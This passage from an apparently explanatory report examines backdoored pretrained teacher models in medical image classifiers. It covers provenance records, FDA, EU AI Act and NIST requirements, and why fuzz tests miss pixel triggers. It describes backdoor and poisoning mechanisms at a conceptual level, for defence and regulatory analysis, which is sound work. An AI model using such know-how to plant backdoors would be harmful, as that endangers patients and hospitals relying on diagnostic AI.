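| The publisher planted a backdoor | No help | No help | No help |
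| The publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned images | No help | No help | No help |
| The original file contains harmful commands | No help | No help | Blocks them |

Someone could check a publisher's honesty by retraining the teacher from the published data and code. This is expensive, and the weights would rarely match exactly, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences grow during training. Even an exact match would not rule out a backdoor, since any poisoned images in the published data would produce it again.

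### Recording the source of each teacher

Software companies keep lists of the components in their products, called software bills of materials. For an AI model, such a list should also cover weights and training data, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have entries for both. A useful record for a student model would include:

- the teacher's name, version, publisher and hash, and where the developer downloaded it
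- the teacher's training data, and any earlier model it was built from
- the layers the developer froze during fine-tuning
- anything else that came from outside, such as a shared prompt

A teacher model is often trained from an earlier teacher model, so a developer who records only the latest upload could miss the file in which the backdoor began.

The record is useful once someone finds a backdoor, though it does not detect one. Suppose a hospital runs 30 classifiers and researchers discover a backdoor in a widely shared radiology teacher. With good records, the hospital can quickly find the students built from that teacher and start with those whose encoders were frozen. Otherwise it has to ask every vendor, and some may not know. An investigator with access to the weights could still recognise frozen layers, because they match the teacher's exactly. Full fine-tuning removes the exact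 match, but the weights may still be close enough to suggest the source.

### Which documents bind manufacturers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) advises manufacturers on security in general and on section 524B, an addition to US device law that took effect in March 2023. The FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. In the European Union, the main provision is Article 15(5) of the AI Act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides definitions in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks that it updated in 2025.

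| Document | Does it bind? | What it calls for | Does it require a backdoor test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Yes, for devices that can connect to the internet | A component list, a plan for handling vulnerabilities and secure development processes | No |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | No | A security risk assessment and general security tests | No |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | No | A risk assessment that covers AI, with two general security tests as a minimum | No |
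| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Yes, for most diagnostic AI from August 2028 | Measures against poisoned data and tampered pretrained components, where appropriate | No particular test |
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | No | Nothing, since it only defines and describes attacks | No |

This fits the view of Abtahi and colleagues that regulators rarely require tests of how well medical AI withstands deliberate attacks. A mandatory backdoor test might help little at present, because a product could pass a weak detector and still contain a backdoor.

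### The FDA's cybersecurity guidance

Section 524B applies to devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts a USB port as a possible connection, so almost any classifier in a hospital would probably qualify. A manufacturer applying to sell such a device must list its commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components.

It is unclear whether a file of weights counts as such a component. The FDA's guidance on third-party software covers source code, updates, end-of-support dates and known vulnerabilities, but not pretrained weights. A manufacturer could therefore list the program that runs a ResNet-50 without saying where the model came from.

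The FDA's guidance on modified devices leaves another gap. Its examples of changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity include algorithm changes that leave the architecture, software structure and connectivity unchanged. Replacing one ResNet-50 teacher with another and retraining the student seems to fit this description, but could introduce a backdoor. The FDA accepts shorter documentation for such changes, though it still requires a component list and intends to consider any known security concerns.

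Other parts of the guidance suit the problem better. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider supply chain risks. It does not think past incidents can show how likely an attack is, so the lack of a confirmed medical backdoor is no reason to leave backdoors out of the assessment. It also advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter the data on it. A classifier designed on that assumption would check that each scan was unchanged since it left the scanner, which would make it harder to add a trigger on the way.

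The tests the FDA recommends look mainly for software flaws, such as known vulnerabilities and hardcoded passwords. None is specific to backdoors in a model's weights.

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA made the February 2026 revision under its procedure for lesser changes, partly to match a new regulation on quality management. The date therefore does not mean that the FDA had just reconsidered AI. The new regulation is binding and requires manufacturers to make sure that suppliers meet their requirements. This is difficult to apply to a free teacher model, because the person who uploaded it has no contract with the manufacturer.

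### The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices

In its 2025 draft, the FDA warns of data poisoning, in which attackers insert false or altered data, and of backdoors planted during training to trigger biased behaviour later. It suggests that manufacturers validate and clean their data, look for anomalies and use hashes to detect changes. These measures concern the training data, so they would not reveal a backdoor in a teacher model when all the clinical images are genuine.

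The FDA asks manufacturers to name the dataset used for pretraining and explain how they obtained the pretrained model. This information goes in the software description, but the security assessment goes in a separate part of the application. A reviewer would have to connect the two to notice that an unfamiliar pretrained model is a security risk.

The two minimum tests are fuzz testing and penetration testing. In fuzz testing, a program receives malformed or random input to see whether it fails. An X-ray with a trigger is a perfectly valid image, and a random image would almost never contain the trigger. For a fixed square of nine black pixels, each with 256 possible brightness values, the chance is

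(1/256)^9, or about 1 in 5 × 10^21

Even if each pixel only had to fall within the darkest tenth of the range, the chance would be one in a billion. Penetration testers try to break into a system as an attacker would. They could search for a backdoor if the manufacturer asked them to, but the draft does not specify this.

Two recommendations that the FDA makes for other reasons might help more. The first is that test data be independent of the training data, for example by coming from different clinical sites, which helps keep an attacker's falsely labelled images out of the test set. The second is to report results by patient group and imaging equipment, which could expose a backdoor that responds to one make of scanner. Neither would reveal a trigger that is absent from the test images.

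The draft is labeled "Not for Implementation", and Blue Goat Cyber, a device-security company, still described it as a draft in October 2026. However, it may already influence reviews. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* that the FDA is asking dramatically more security questions about AI devices, including questions on data poisoning. This is the firm's own impression, but it suggests that manufacturers who ignore the draft could face delays.

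### The EU AI Act and the NIST taxonomy

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act is the closest thing to a legal duty to guard against backdoored pretrained models. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and deal with attacks on the training data or on "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)". An AI medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it, which is generally the case for diagnostic software.

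Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm CMS, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the same dates and lists 2 August 2027 as the previous deadline for regulated products.

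"Standalone" here refers to uses that the Act lists separately, such as screening job applicants, not to software sold without hardware. A pneumonia classifier sold as a program is still a medical device, so the 2028 date applies. Software for emergency triage might face the earlier date because the Act lists that use separately.

The phrase "where appropriate" leaves open how much a manufacturer has to do. One manufacturer could argue that it's enough to check a signature and record the teacher's source, while another might have to retrain the network or test it for triggers. Technical standards could settle this, but CMS lists delays to standards and guidance among the reasons for the postponement.

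NIST's taxonomy distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, which changes the model itself. It covers pretrained models that an attacker has backdoored under supply-chain attacks, and NIST notes that these backdoors can persist after fine-tuning. A manufacturer could use these categories in the threat assessment that the FDA recommends, but they do not provide a test or an acceptable level of risk.

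The health sector also has voluntary guidance. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* cites a November 2025 document from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, whose cybersecurity group has more than 400 member organisations. The document lists model poisoning as a threat that needs dedicated defences. Tamang also points out that management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 help organisations set policy but do not themselves provide technical evidence that a model is safe.

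### Whether to avoid standard components

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova and colleagues go further than these documents. They advise developers of security-critical systems not to rely only on standard components, such as pretrained architectures and public datasets, and not to disclose design specifications.

The evidence for this advice comes from attacks on the input to clean models. The attacks used adversarial patterns computed on one model and tested on another that the attacker could not fully inspect. Differences in training data between the two models made the attacks considerably weaker, and differences in architecture weakened them further. Nobody had tampered with a teacher model or its training data, so applying the advice to backdoors requires a further argument.

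One test gives some support for using private data, because Poison-then-Hide failed when the developer's images were very different from the attacker's. But the attack also failed in a test where the developer had clean copies of every poisoned image, and a developer who uses private data is less likely to have those copies.

Avoiding standard pretrained weights could be counterproductive. A developer who replaces a well-known ImageNet file with an obscure one gets weights that fewer people have examined and whose hash is harder to confirm. Training from scratch avoids pretrained weights altogether, but it can make a classifier useless when scans are scarce, as Kršul and colleagues found with their smallest dataset. Bortsova and colleagues found that the more pretraining improved performance, the better adversarial patterns transferred between pretrained models. The developers who most need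 pretraining may therefore also be the most exposed to these attacks.

Keeping the design secret helps mainly against an attacker who wants to imitate a particular classifier, and does little against one who publishes a backdoored teacher model and waits for developers to use it. Secrecy also conflicts with FDA recommendations that manufacturers give users a component list and publish a summary with the type of model and the source of its data. Hospitals need some of this information to tell whether a compromised teacher affects them.

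The advice is easier to follow if "only" is taken literally, because a developer can then fine-tune a standard teacher on private scans, as many hospitals would do anyway. Abtahi and colleagues propose another way to reduce dependence on one source, by running several different models and having clinicians review the cases where the models disagree. A trigger planted in one teacher would be less likely to fool a student of an unrelated teacher. Abtahi and colleagues have not validated the proposal or assessed its cost, and a hospital would need reliable records to know that the teachers were unrelated.
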